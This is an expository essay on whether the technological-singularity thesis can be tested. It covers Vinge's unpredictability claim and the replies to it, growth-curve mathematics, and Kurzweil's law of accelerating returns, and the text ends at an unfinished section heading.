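# Forecasting a technological singularity: can the thesis be tested, and can it guide planning?

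## What a technological singularity is said to be

A technological singularity is a supposed future point at which technological change becomes so fast, or the minds that drive it so capable, that human affairs change beyond recognition. Some writers use the term for a burst of extremely rapid change, some for minds that far exceed the best human ones, and some only for the limit of what anyone can now foresee. Many combine these meanings without saying so, which makes it hard to decide what evidence would prove them right or wrong.

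### Origin of the idea

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, often because its value goes to infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) derives the technological term from this usage, with the rate of progress as the function. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* recounts an older sense, used by the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote of "singular points" where a tiny cause decides a large outcome. Prediction fails at such a point, though every quantity stays finite. His examples include a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside and a spark in a forest.

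The word "singularity" came into discussions of technology through two mathematicians, Ulam and von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, a 1958 memoir of his friend, Ulam recalled a conversation they had about the ever faster progress of technology. That progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. The remark is a single second-hand sentence, with no date or cause given for the singularity.

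In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that machines designing better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

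Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer and mathematician at San Diego State University, popularized the term. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence, and that progress would then run much faster. He saw four ways this could happen: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

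The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote the best-known books on the subject, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He argues from history rather than from a future invention, proposing a "law of accelerating returns" under which technological progress has long been speeding up.

Replying to critics in 1998, Vinge conceded that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was its suggestion that something becomes infinite, which he had never meant. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained his choice of the word with two analogies. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, and in physics it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. The objection that nothing physical can grow to infinity therefore does not apply to his version of the thesis.

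### Nine meanings and three claims

Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, a survey he wrote at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, collected nine meanings from the literature:

- accelerating change;
- technology that improves itself;
- an intelligence explosion;
- the emergence of superintelligence;
- a prediction horizon;
- a shift to a new form of organisation;
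- a crisis that growing complexity brings on;
- the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve;
- infinite progress in a finite time.

Few people, if any, defend the last. Some of the others conflict. An inflexion point is when growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, so a writer who uses "singularity" in that sense expects growth to slow afterwards. In D. J. LePoire's model, which Sandberg's survey includes, physics reached that point in about 1925.

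On the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the discussion into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. The strong version of accelerating change holds that technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict it. That is hard to reconcile with an event horizon beyond which people can predict nothing.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had drawn a similar division in 1998, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, a debate that the economist Robin Hanson organised. Bostrom separated three claims. Verticality means that technological development at some point becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence means the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence, though Vinge also allowed for augmented humans. Unpredictability means that beyond some point people can predict nothing, except perhaps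 what follows directly from physics.

Bostrom then asked whether a singularity would have happened if the first two claims came true and the third failed. He thought the question was purely about terminology but worth settling, so that people would not talk past one another. In his reply, Vinge partly settled it for his own usage. He held to superhuman intelligence and to forms of progress that people would find harder to understand, and he called Verticality "just a plausible side effect".

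Verticality does not require Superintelligence. Bostrom's own example is mature nanotechnology, meaning machines that can assemble almost anything from molecules, in a world without superhuman minds. He expected progress there to be very fast by present standards, but he would not have called it a singularity, because designing complex machines would remain a huge task and several years would pass before nanotechnology made most things. The example also shows that the definition is imprecise, since "extremely great" has no number attached. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a number. It claims that AI able to substitute for human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade. Anyone who has agreed on a unit of progress could check this tenfold speed-up against records. Vinge's 2005 talk shows how widely believers can disagree about pace.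 A "soft takeoff" would last years, while a "hard takeoff" might take less than 100 hours.

Superintelligence can also arrive without any acceleration. Sandberg describes a simple model, after Yudkowsky, in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year until it passes the human level. Observers may feel that machines have suddenly leapt ahead, even though the pace never changed, because people notice differences near their own level more than differences far below it. Testing whether superintelligence has arrived requires comparing a mind with the best humans across nearly all intellectual work, and a graph of economic growth can't replace that comparison. The comparison also needs a stated standard, because a measure of speed could establish what Vinge called "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind that runs much faster, but could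 hardly establish the strong kind, which differs in quality. Vinge doubted that a thousand years of thinking by a speeded-up dog would produce one human insight.

Some people think Unpredictability has already happened. The SF Encyclopedia reports the view that earlier versions of our culture could not have predicted present life, with its internet and mobile phones. On this view, Unpredictability required neither superhuman minds nor a vertical curve. Sandberg's survey describes a more formal case, a model by Hamacher in which supply and demand repeatedly set a price. For some supply and demand curves, the price moves chaotically, so a small error about today's state grows exponentially and soon ruins the forecast. An ordinary market can therefore have a prediction horizon.

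Bostrom stressed that Unpredictability is a strong claim, since it means that knowledge of the later world is impossible, not merely scarce today. Specific forecasts written down beforehand would refute it if they did clearly better than guesswork. But nobody can score forecasts about a world with superhuman intelligence until that world exists. Before then, researchers can test a weaker claim, that forecasts of technology go wrong sooner than they used to.

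Sandberg wrote that historical data on the rate of change can probably neither support nor dispute the intelligence-explosion and prediction-horizon models, because such data bear only on a process already under way. Bostrom eventually dropped the word "singularity". In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, he sets aside the "miscellaneous notions" that people gather under the name.

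### The growth curves

Disputes over Verticality are largely about the shape of a curve. Exponential growth proceeds at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same. A logistic curve looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling, forming an S. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate itself keeps rising, so doubling times shrink. Hyperbolic growth is a kind of super-exponential growth that would reach infinity at a definite date. That date is the equation's finite-time singularity, which is a property of the equation, not an observed event.

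In this example, a quantity starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year, compounded continuously. In the formulas, *t* is the number of years.

| Curve | Formula | After 5 years | After 9 years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(0.1t) | 1.65 | 2.46 | Doubles every 6.9 years |
| Logistic, ceiling 100 | 100 / (1 + 99e^(−0.1t)) | 1.64 | 2.42 | Passes 50 in year 46, then flattens |
| Hyperbola | 10 / (10 − t) | 2 | 10 | Infinite at year 10 |

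The hyperbola takes five years to double, then two and a half, then one and a quarter. Each interval is half the one before, so infinitely many of them add up to ten years.

After nine years, the exponential and logistic curves differ by about 1.5%. Few measurements of an economy or a technology are that exact, so a forecaster with nine years of good data could not distinguish endless growth from growth that will stop at 100. The gap is only 6% in year 20, and it reaches 19% in year 30. A close fit to an exponential therefore provides very little evidence about whether a ceiling exists. The hyperbola is distinguishable much earlier, but only because this one is steep.

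Sandberg's survey contains the general rule behind that steepness, in which knowledge X grows at the rate gX^φ. Here g is a constant, and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up further growth. Growth is exponential if φ equals 1, and X reaches infinity at a finite date if φ is greater than 1. The hyperbola in the table has φ = 2. With φ = 1.1 and the same start, the curve reaches infinity in year 100 instead of year 10, and after nine years it stands at 2.57, close to the exponential's 2.46. A small error in the exponent can therefore shift the supposed date by decades. Some super-exponential growth never reaches infinity. If the percentage growth rate rises only in step with the logarithm of X, growth is doubly exponential, which is extremely fast but finite at every date.

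A plain exponential curve has no special date. The writer Damien Broderick called the singularity "the Spike" because the curve of technology looks like one on a graph, but on an exponential curve the spike's position depends on the graph's scale. A graph that ends ten years earlier or later, with its vertical axis rescaled to match, shows the same bend near its right-hand edge. Anyone who derives a singularity from exponential growth has to add a threshold, such as a level of computing power at which something new happens, and defend it separately.

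Sandberg reports that economists often choose growth equations that cannot reach infinity in finite time, some because they think infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. He disagreed with rejecting equations for this reason, since Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain singularities, which mark the limits of the theories without making them useless elsewhere. A growth equation may likewise describe the present well and break down later, when some factor outside it takes over. The defence is reasonable, but whoever uses a hyperbola must say how far it is supposed to hold. In year 9 of the example, data can contradict the claim that the curve will hold until the quantity has grown tenfold, but no data can contradict the claim that it will hold until something changes.

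### What would make the thesis testable

To be testable, the thesis must name the quantity that is supposed to grow. "Technology" has no unit, and world output, population and computing power per dollar can follow different curves in the same decade. Forecasters also have to choose the quantity before they look at the data. Alexander Chislenko, another participant in Hanson's debate, observed that enthusiasts had first watched the population explosion, then energy consumption when population growth slowed, then expansion into space, and finally computer memory and speed. He suggested that people focus most on whatever is about to peak. Vinge accepted the observation but thought computing was a special case, because powerful hardware could plausibly lead to superhuman intelligence. If he is right, the case for watching hardware depends on that link, not on how fast hardware improves.

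Testing the thesis also requires a rival curve whose numbers are fixed in advance. In the example, raising the logistic ceiling from 100 to 1,000 shrinks the gap from the exponential in year 30 from 19% to about 2%. A sceptic who may raise the ceiling whenever growth continues can never be proved wrong, and neither can a believer who may postpone the date at which the hyperbola reaches infinity.

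Finally, the claim needs an observation that would count against it. World population once provided a clear test. Several authors fitted it to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date, and Sandberg notes that population has departed from the curve since 1970. For Superintelligence, Vinge's 2005 talk listed symptoms of failure: large software projects collapse, demand for hardware falls behind its improvement, and software proves too weak to support radical hardware research. These are real commitments, though he did not say how many collapsed projects would be enough. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. This range sets a date by which the claim can be judged, but somebody still has to decide what performance, by which machine, network or augmented person, would count as greater than human.

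## The view that the future beyond superhuman intelligence cannot be foreseen

Vinge thought that nobody could say much beforehand about what would follow once a machine, a network or an augmented person first surpassed the best human minds, even if everyone agreed on when that would happen. Bostrom labelled this claim Unpredictability. A forecaster who accepts it in full has no reason to study what happens afterwards.

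### Vinge's case

Vinge argued mainly by analogy. In one of his favourite examples, a time machine brings Mark Twain to the present, where somebody could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, though nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Vinge told Orban in 2008 that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing that afternoon (*Remembering Vernor Vinge*).

The analogy rests on an argument about how people forecast human affairs. Anyone who predicts an election, a war or a new product has to model what the people whose decisions will settle the outcome want, what they know and which options they will think of. Forecasters can do this because their minds are much like the minds of the people they model. Once superhuman minds exist, their decisions will settle the important outcomes, and a forecaster would have to work out which options such a mind would find and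 choose. Anyone who could do that reliably would already be about as capable as that mind.

Vinge's 1993 essay adds a reason to doubt even the forecaster's basic concepts. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech allows, to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and to grow or shrink to fit the problem. Human ideas about motive, rivalry, good and evil assume separate and lasting individuals. Without such individuals, the question of what each one wants may have no clear answer.

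Vinge says that science fiction writers were the first to notice the difficulty. Those who tried to work out in detail what technology might do felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations put it in the near future. Vinge placed the wall at the point where extrapolating technology produces minds greater than the writer's own. The writers' experience is weak evidence about forecasting, because a novelist needs characters whom readers can follow and a forecaster does not.

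*Re: The Singularity*, a 1998 post to the Extropians email list, distinguishes Vinge's worry from ordinary failures of prediction. Vinge worried that people would be unable to imagine the possibilities at all. People in 1798 could not have predicted 1898, but Benjamin Franklin had already thought of cryonics, the preservation of bodies for later revival. He could imagine it without knowing whether it would happen.

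### How Vinge narrowed the claim

Vinge called things beyond the singularity "completely unknowable" in *Singular Visionary*, a Wired interview that a participant quoted in the 1998 debate about his concept. Hanson had invited 34 people to comment, and thirteen did. Vinge replied to them, and two weeks of open discussion followed on the Extropians list. Vinge remarked that people usually doubted whether anyone could build a mind equal to a human one, but these critics mostly doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

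In his replies, he argued only that superhuman intelligence seemed a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. By "singularity" he meant only a place where a simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. This is a much weaker idea than a wall, because it allows that such a description exists.

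Vinge still held the strong version of this view as an intuition, but admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's objections. He had also come to find a less extreme possibility plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is no deeper than a person but draws on extraordinarily good intuition supplied by vast unconscious machinery. He thought people could imagine such a creature fairly well, since self-awareness is probably also a small part of what goes on in a human mind.

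In *Singularity*, a message to the list, Hanson (1998) found little to object to in the refined wording and said the real dispute was now about timing. Most thoughtful people would grant that our descendants might become hard to imagine over a billion years, but Vinge thought it likely that this would happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines, and that those machines were only decades away. Hanson took Vinge's reason to be that progress speeds up when the processors that do the thinking get faster, and he raised two difficulties. First, progress sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, although brains ran no faster. Second, computers then became much faster without much increase in the rate of progress.

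Hal Finney answered the second point in the discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He suggested that computers might still do too little of the world's thinking to make a noticeable difference, and that simulation tools might have to pass some threshold first. He may have been right, but explaining why the effect had not appeared is not evidence that it would.

Nine days after his first message, Hanson was less satisfied. He complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come when superhumans did, and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about when and how fast this would happen. The complaint is fair, because nobody in the debate proposed a way to measure how understandable a form of progress is. Without one, the claim "qualitatively less understandable" is easy to defend but hard to test.

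Vinge did not keep to the milder wording. He told Orban in 2008 that he was probably more strongly on the side of the event horizon than most people. In Blaschke's interview, he called the world after the singularity "intrinsically unknowable" to people on our side of it. Brand also reports, in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, a summary of one of Vinge's talks, that Vinge called the other side unknowable. The milder and stronger versions of the claim need to be assessed separately.

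### The replies

Bostrom objected to the strong version on the grounds that if nobody can know anything about the later world, nobody can know how present actions will affect it, so there is no reason to try to steer the outcome. This doesn't prove the strong version false, since an unwelcome limit on knowledge may still be real. But the strong version conflicts with advice that Vinge gave. In 1993 he wrote that people have the freedom to set the initial conditions, though he compared the task to starting an avalanche, where the right nudge may not be clear. In 1998 he called speculation about superhumans a matter of life and death if the takeoff is slow. In both remarks he assumed that people can foresee some effects of their actions.

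Bostrom then proposed the track hypothesis as a way to predict the world after superhuman intelligence. He argued that people will build the first superhuman agents, or become them, and can therefore influence what those agents value. A superhuman agent would have no reason to abandon its most basic values merely because it was clever, and its technology would let it reshape the world to fit them. The world should then settle into one of a fairly small number of end states, each containing as much as possible of whatever the agent values. To list these end states, a forecaster would ask which values the most influential people are likely to hold at about the time the first superintelligence appears.

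Bostrom acknowledged some limits to the track hypothesis. Someone who knew that an agent wanted to maximise pleasure might still be unable to calculate which arrangement of matter would do so, or to imagine what life there would feel like. The hypothesis also assumes that the builders make no serious mistake. Bostrom granted that a superintelligence might want to turn the universe into park benches, but found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one that did. Accident is the greater difficulty, because a forecaster can list the values that powerful people hold but not those that an agent could acquire by error. The hypothesis is therefore reliable only to the extent that builders control what they build.

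He offered two further predictions that depend less on particular values. A superintelligence would spread through space in an expanding sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and if several independent agents competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. Vinge's picture of minds that merge and divide bears on the second prediction, because economic analysis depends on identifying who is competing with whom. Vinge used bacteria to imagine competition without fixed individuals. Bacteria exchange genes across a very wide range of types, so losers as well as winners contribute to later solutions. Vinge introduced this picture, with a smile, as one "possible flavor of unknowability", though it is also a forecast about superhuman life.

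Hanson criticized the goldfish analogy, which assumes that minds stand on a single ladder and that none can understand another much higher up. He thought that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans have general language and can reason about things unlike themselves, so they may already have passed the threshold that matters. In *Incomprehensible Minds* (1998), he argued that minds as incomprehensible to us as we are to ants would imply a terrible failing of the sciences of mind, which have developed many useful concepts for describing minds. Groups already understand and manage systems too complex for any one member. Hanson expected our view of the future to fade "into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than end at a sharp horizon.

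This is a strong reply to the view that the future beyond superhuman intelligence cannot be foreseen, but understanding how a mind works in general is not enough to predict its choices. An economist may understand very well how traders think and still be unable to predict a share's price next month. The fog Hanson describes could still hide most of what a planner wants to know.

Damien Sullivan, another participant, extended the same idea with a result from computer science. A universal computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, and a person with enough paper can act as one. Sullivan concluded that a superhuman mind would differ from ours as a newer computer differs from an older one, and that a person with time and data could follow its thoughts. He added that he might never know if he was wrong. But a calculation that takes a thousand years to reproduce an hour of superhuman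 thought would come too late to be a forecast, though it may eventually provide understanding.

Finney made a more modest point about insects. Even if they lack real understanding, they have a model of the world that predicts some of what people do. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, some of whom would try to catch them. Lice and cockroaches thrive around people without understanding human society. Finney inferred that humans could likewise predict some simple aspects of superhuman behaviour. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because evolution had a very long time to fit insects to their surroundings, while forecasters have to be right about superhuman minds before meeting any.

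The philosopher Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because he thought the limits on a superhuman intelligence would come from the outside world. A very fast thinker would still have to carry out experiments and wait for the results. It would also need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines that work at their own speeds. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before clear gains in productivity appeared, because firms first had to reorganise their work.

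Suppose that a mind runs a thousand times faster than a human one and needs the result of an experiment that takes thirty days. The wait is equivalent to about 82 years of human thinking time, but human observers still have thirty days in which to revise their forecasts. More's argument therefore does little to show that people could understand superhuman plans, but it suggests that they would have time to watch those plans unfold. More allowed that physical change could be much faster if advanced nanotechnology and robotics arrived before the superintelligence. Vinge thought it plausible that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on the people who stayed behind.

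### Moves and results

Chess shows where the argument from modelling goes too far. A novice can predict very confidently that a champion will win, even without being able to predict the champion's next move. Anyone who could always predict the moves would be able to play like a champion. In the Elo rating system, which chess federations use, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should on average score 91% of the available points, and one rated 800 points above should score 99%. The result therefore becomes easier to predict as the gap widens, even though the stronger player's moves become harder to foresee.

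Vinge himself made a forecast of this type. He once suggested that, after the singularity, any goal would be attainable if a human could state it and measure success objectively. This predicts results without requiring knowledge of the methods. In 1998 he accepted that the quantum theorist Michael Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain out of reach.

The chess forecast relies on more than a difference in ability, however. The novice knows that the champion wants to win, the rules permit only three results, and past games provide the ratings. With a superhuman agent, a forecaster may know none of this. The forecaster can safely predict only that if the agent wants something that physics allows, it will probably get it. Bostrom's track hypothesis is an attempt to supply the missing knowledge of the goal. Even someone who correctly predicts that the champion will win can say very little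 about where the pieces will stand at the end. People affected by a superhuman agent might care more about what it did to their surroundings on the way than about whether it reached its goal.

### Ignorance now and ignorance in principle

Not knowing what lies beyond superhuman intelligence does not prove that it is impossible to know, which is what Vinge's strong version requires. Hanson pointed out that researchers had learned a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious attention. Nielsen gave a sharper example. In 1982, two groups of researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only elementary facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s. Physicists could therefore have derived this permanent limit on future technology decades earlier. Some of what people do not know about superhuman minds may also be derivable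 from facts they already have.

To show that the future beyond superhuman intelligence is unknowable in principle, one would have to show that no human method can predict it in time. The best candidate is a decision that nobody can predict without doing all the thinking that the superhuman mind does, because a slower forecaster would always finish after the event. An agent's detailed plans, like the moves in chess, may well be unpredictable for this reason. It doesn't follow that broad outcomes are too, because a forecaster can often predict those without doing all that thinking.

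### Could anything refute the claim beforehand?

Nielsen took prediction to mean giving different possible futures different probabilities. Before the 1996 American election, for example, nobody could be certain that Clinton would beat Dole, but the available information justified giving a Clinton victory a very high probability. If the world after superhuman intelligence were completely unknowable, every future would deserve the same probability, including those that break the laws of physics. Nielsen called it ridiculous to claim that people can make no useful predictions about that world. He is right about this version of the view, and people can reject it before superhuman intelligence arrives.

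On a more careful version of this view, physics will remain predictable, but human forecasts of what superhuman minds will choose and what societies they will form will be no better than guesses. No observation made today can settle that, though machines that outperform people in a single field provide partial evidence. People can foresee the results of a chess program's play even though they could not play as well themselves, so weaker minds can sometimes foresee what stronger ones will achieve. But chess has fixed rules and a known aim, so a defender of Vinge can reasonably answer that the test was too easy.

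Astronomy offers little further evidence either way. If Bostrom is right about expansion into space, and superhuman minds have arisen elsewhere, their effects might be visible. Vinge thought the singularity might explain why we see no other civilisations, since they could have become too strange for us to interact with, but he wrote that self-destruction would explain it better. The lack of visible civilisations is compatible with both explanations, and with there being no other civilisations at all.

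Anyone testing the claim must also specify for whom the future is unforeseeable. Michael Lorrey argued on the list that the singularity is a horizon that always recedes, because people who improve their own minds can see further ahead as they go. Vinge agreed that "horizon" would be the better word for a person who became greater than human. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as that from chimpanzee to human, and because he doubted that the person would remain the same person. He compared the change to an embryo becoming a child, for which "horizon" seemed to him a poor word. The forecasts used to test the claim must therefore come from unaugmented people. They also need resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding afterwards whether each forecast came true.

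### What forecasters can still ask

The argument that people cannot model superior minds does not apply to the date when superhuman intelligence arrives, because that date depends on human research, money and hardware. In a message quoted by Legg (1998) in *Re: Singularity*, a participant called den Otter replied to Lorrey that the emergence of superintelligence would be a real event at a fixed time. Vinge gave dates of his own. In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) also divided the possibilities, for planning purposes, into no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He called betting foolish but still ranked particular scenarios. He put a very hard takeoff from finely distributed computing first, and second he put no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software.

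The date can be forecast, but not easily. Vinge's 1993 essay describes a workshop held the year before, where some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Others thought the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, the first gap would take about 15 years to close and the second about 50. Vinge also expected developing the software to involve many false starts, and thought the decisive step might surprise even the researchers who took it.

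Warning signs can be observed for the same reason. Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas to become commonplace sooner. When he began writing in the 1960s, he found it easy to think of ideas that took decades to spread, but by 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months, though he admitted that his own imagination might be to blame. In 1998 he added that the best research groups would no longer be short of scientists and engineers, that unemployment would persist instead of jobs moving to new sectors, and that builders of very large software systems would turn from strict engineering to less predictable methods modelled on biology. He set no thresholds for these signs, and ordinary automation could produce several of them without any superhuman mind. A forecaster would therefore need to say in advance how much of each would count, and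 over what period.

Physics and mathematics limit what can happen even after superhuman intelligence emerges. Nielsen's examples include the uncertainty principle, the impossibility of sending signals faster than light, and mathematical problems that no algorithm can solve. These limits apply to any mind, whatever its intelligence or goals, so an order sent from Earth could not reach the nearest star beyond the Sun in less than four years. They rule out some futures but don't show which of the others will happen. Forecasters already struggle to predict how social, political and economic institutions will develop, and Nielsen was unsure whether anyone could say much about how they would develop after superhuman intelligence.

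## The view that history already follows an accelerating curve

Forecasters who cannot model a superhuman mind can still try to date its arrival by extending a curve from the past. Those who do this claim that technological change has been speeding up for centuries or longer, regularly enough to project forward. In Bostrom's terms, they defend Verticality, the claim that development becomes extremely fast. Their evidence is the historical record, so researchers can test this version of the thesis without waiting for a superhuman machine.

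### The law of accelerating returns

In *What's Your Law?*, Kurzweil (2004) argued that evolution, in which he includes technology, speeds up because each stage supplies more capable methods for creating the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. For example, engineers design new processors on computers that contain the previous ones.

Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, explains the feedback in more detail. More efficient tools make it easier to generate, test and communicate ideas, and they free time and energy for research. He estimates that a courier on horseback carried a letter at about 0.03 bits per second, while the telegraph transmitted about 3, the first data links between computers in the 1960s about 300, and fibre-optic cables billions. Speed rose a hundredfold in the century or so between the telegraph and the first data links, then roughly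 ten-millionfold over about the next forty years.

Kurzweil claims that the rate of technological progress doubles every decade. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he complained that people expect the future to be much like their present. He expected the twenty-first century to bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the 2001 rate. This is consistent with the doubling. If the first decade runs at twice the starting rate, the second at four times and the tenth at 1,024 times, the ten decades add up to 20,460 years. However, nobody can check the total because there is no unit for a year of progress.

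The price of computing does have a unit. Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second a thousand dollars would buy, from the electromechanical calculators of the early twentieth century to the integrated circuits of his own day. His graph has a linear time axis and a logarithmic vertical axis, so constant exponential growth would make a straight line, but his points curve upwards. He found that the doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by 2001.

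This series is the best evidence for Kurzweil's law. It covers five technologies (electromechanical switches, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits), so the improvement did not depend on any one of them. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, but he argues that a successor then takes over and that the chain of S-curves keeps accelerating. However, the claim of acceleration, as opposed to plain exponential growth, depends on a doubling time that shortened twice. Two changes in a century are few observations for a law, and both concern a single product.

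Even if the acceleration is real, it does not give a date for the singularity. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) places Kurzweil's estimates among the doubly exponential curves, which stay finite at every date. Kurzweil agrees that the singularity does not depend on reaching infinity. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are finite but outsiders find it difficult to see further. He therefore has to choose a threshold to set a date. In *The Singularity Is Near* he chose 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. That date depends on how much intelligence a given amount of computing power yields, which cannot be worked out from a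 series of prices.

### The plot of historical milestones

Kurzweil's other main piece of evidence is a chart that goes back much further. For great events in the history of life and technology, it plots the time until the next event against how long ago each event happened. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line from the origin of life to the computer.

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) reanalyses two lists of such events. The first, which the physicist Theodore Modis compiled and Kurzweil used, has 27 entries, from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. The second, by Alexander Panov, has 20, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. Earlier researchers had fitted a hyperbola to the frequency of events in each list. The fitted frequency in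 year *t* is 2.054/(2029 − *t*) events a year for the first list and 1.886/(2027 − *t*) for the second. Under both formulas, the wait for the next event is roughly half the time left until the end date, 2029 or 2027, so events crowd together without limit as that date approaches.

The earlier results agree to within two years, but Bellina and colleagues could not reproduce that agreement. Their fits gave 2058 for the first list, with an error of about 18 years, and 2016 for the second, with an error of about 3 years. 2016 passed without the endless stream of milestones that the second fit implied. Bellina and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier results partly to fitting technique, and note that the date depends strongly on where the data end.

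The estimated date is unstable because the old events do little to constrain it. Agriculture began about 11,000 years ago, so moving the end date from 2029 to 2129 changes the wait that the formula predicts after agriculture by less than 1%, too little to detect in the archaeological record. The same move lengthens the predicted wait after the Industrial Revolution by about 43%. Nearly all the information about the date therefore comes from the last few entries. These are also the hardest to choose, since it is a matter of opinion whether a recent development such as the internet belongs in the same class as the first mammals.

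Kurzweil answered the charge that he had picked events to suit his case by plotting fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. This is a good response to concerns about personal bias, but it does not address a bias that all modern compilers share. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that human memory compresses the distant past, giving about as much space to the last decade as to the last century or the last millennium. Events would then seem to converge on the present to observers in any period.

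The Modis list has the pattern we would expect if Schmidhuber's suggestion is right. If the past is divided into tenfold spans, from 100 to 1,000 years ago, from 1,000 to 10,000, and so on up to ten billion, each of the eight spans contains two to four milestones. Any list with roughly the same number of milestones in each span produces a straight line on Kurzweil's plot. Real hyperbolic acceleration would produce the same line, so we cannot tell from the line which explanation is correct.

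Lists compiled in an earlier period could show whether the first formula is right or memory is responsible. If the formula is right, a list compiled in 1900 should show milestones still about 63 years apart at that time. If memory is responsible, the gaps on that list should shrink to a few years just before 1900, and a hyperbola fitted to it should reach infinity soon afterwards.

The graph's axes also cause problems. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's line to the present and found that the singularity should already be imminent, not forty years away. Kurzweil replied by email that extending a log-log plot is invalid. He wrote that a graph with a linear time axis can be extended, provided one has also shown that the trend will not level off. Kevin Kelly objected more broadly on his website The Technium that any such graph places a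 singularity at time zero, which is now.

Kelly's point follows from how the graph is constructed. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of the time before the present, so the step from ten million years ago to one million is as long as the step from ten years ago to one, and the present lies infinitely far along the axis. On a straight line with the slope of Kurzweil's, the wait between events is a fixed fraction of how long ago they happened, so it shrinks to zero at the present, no matter what year the author drew the graph. Kurzweil's reply to Drum is correct, but it also means that the milestone plot cannot support 2045 or any other date for the singularity.

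### More people, more ideas

Population is a safer test because it doesn't require anyone to choose which events count as milestones. The economist Michael Kremer also proposed a mechanism for its growth in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which combines two old assumptions. The first is that everyone can use an idea once one person has had it, so a larger population, with more potential inventors, improves its technology faster. The second, from Malthus, is that technology limits how many people the land can feed, and the population grows until it reaches that limit.

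Neither assumption produces runaway growth alone. In Kremer's model a constant population would improve its technology at a constant percentage rate, which is only exponential, and with fixed technology the population would stop at its limit. Together they form a loop. More people produce more ideas, the ideas feed more people, and the percentage growth rate of the population rises in proportion to its size. If *N* is the population and *k* a constant, the growth rate per head is *kN*, and the whole population grows at

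dN/dt = kN × N = kN².

To solve this, divide both sides by N². The left-hand side, (1/N²)(dN/dt), is the rate at which 1/N falls. The equation therefore requires 1/N to fall by the same amount, *k*, every year. A quantity that falls steadily reaches zero at a definite date, which we can call *t**, so 1/N = k(t* − t). Turning this upside down gives the hyperbola

N = C/(t* − t), with C = 1/k.

When 1/N reaches zero, N is infinite.

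Kremer found that over most of history the growth rate of world population was roughly proportional to its level. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another, and found that those that started with more people went on to have faster technological change and population growth. This comparison supports the first half of the loop without relying on any fitted curve.

### The doomsday equation

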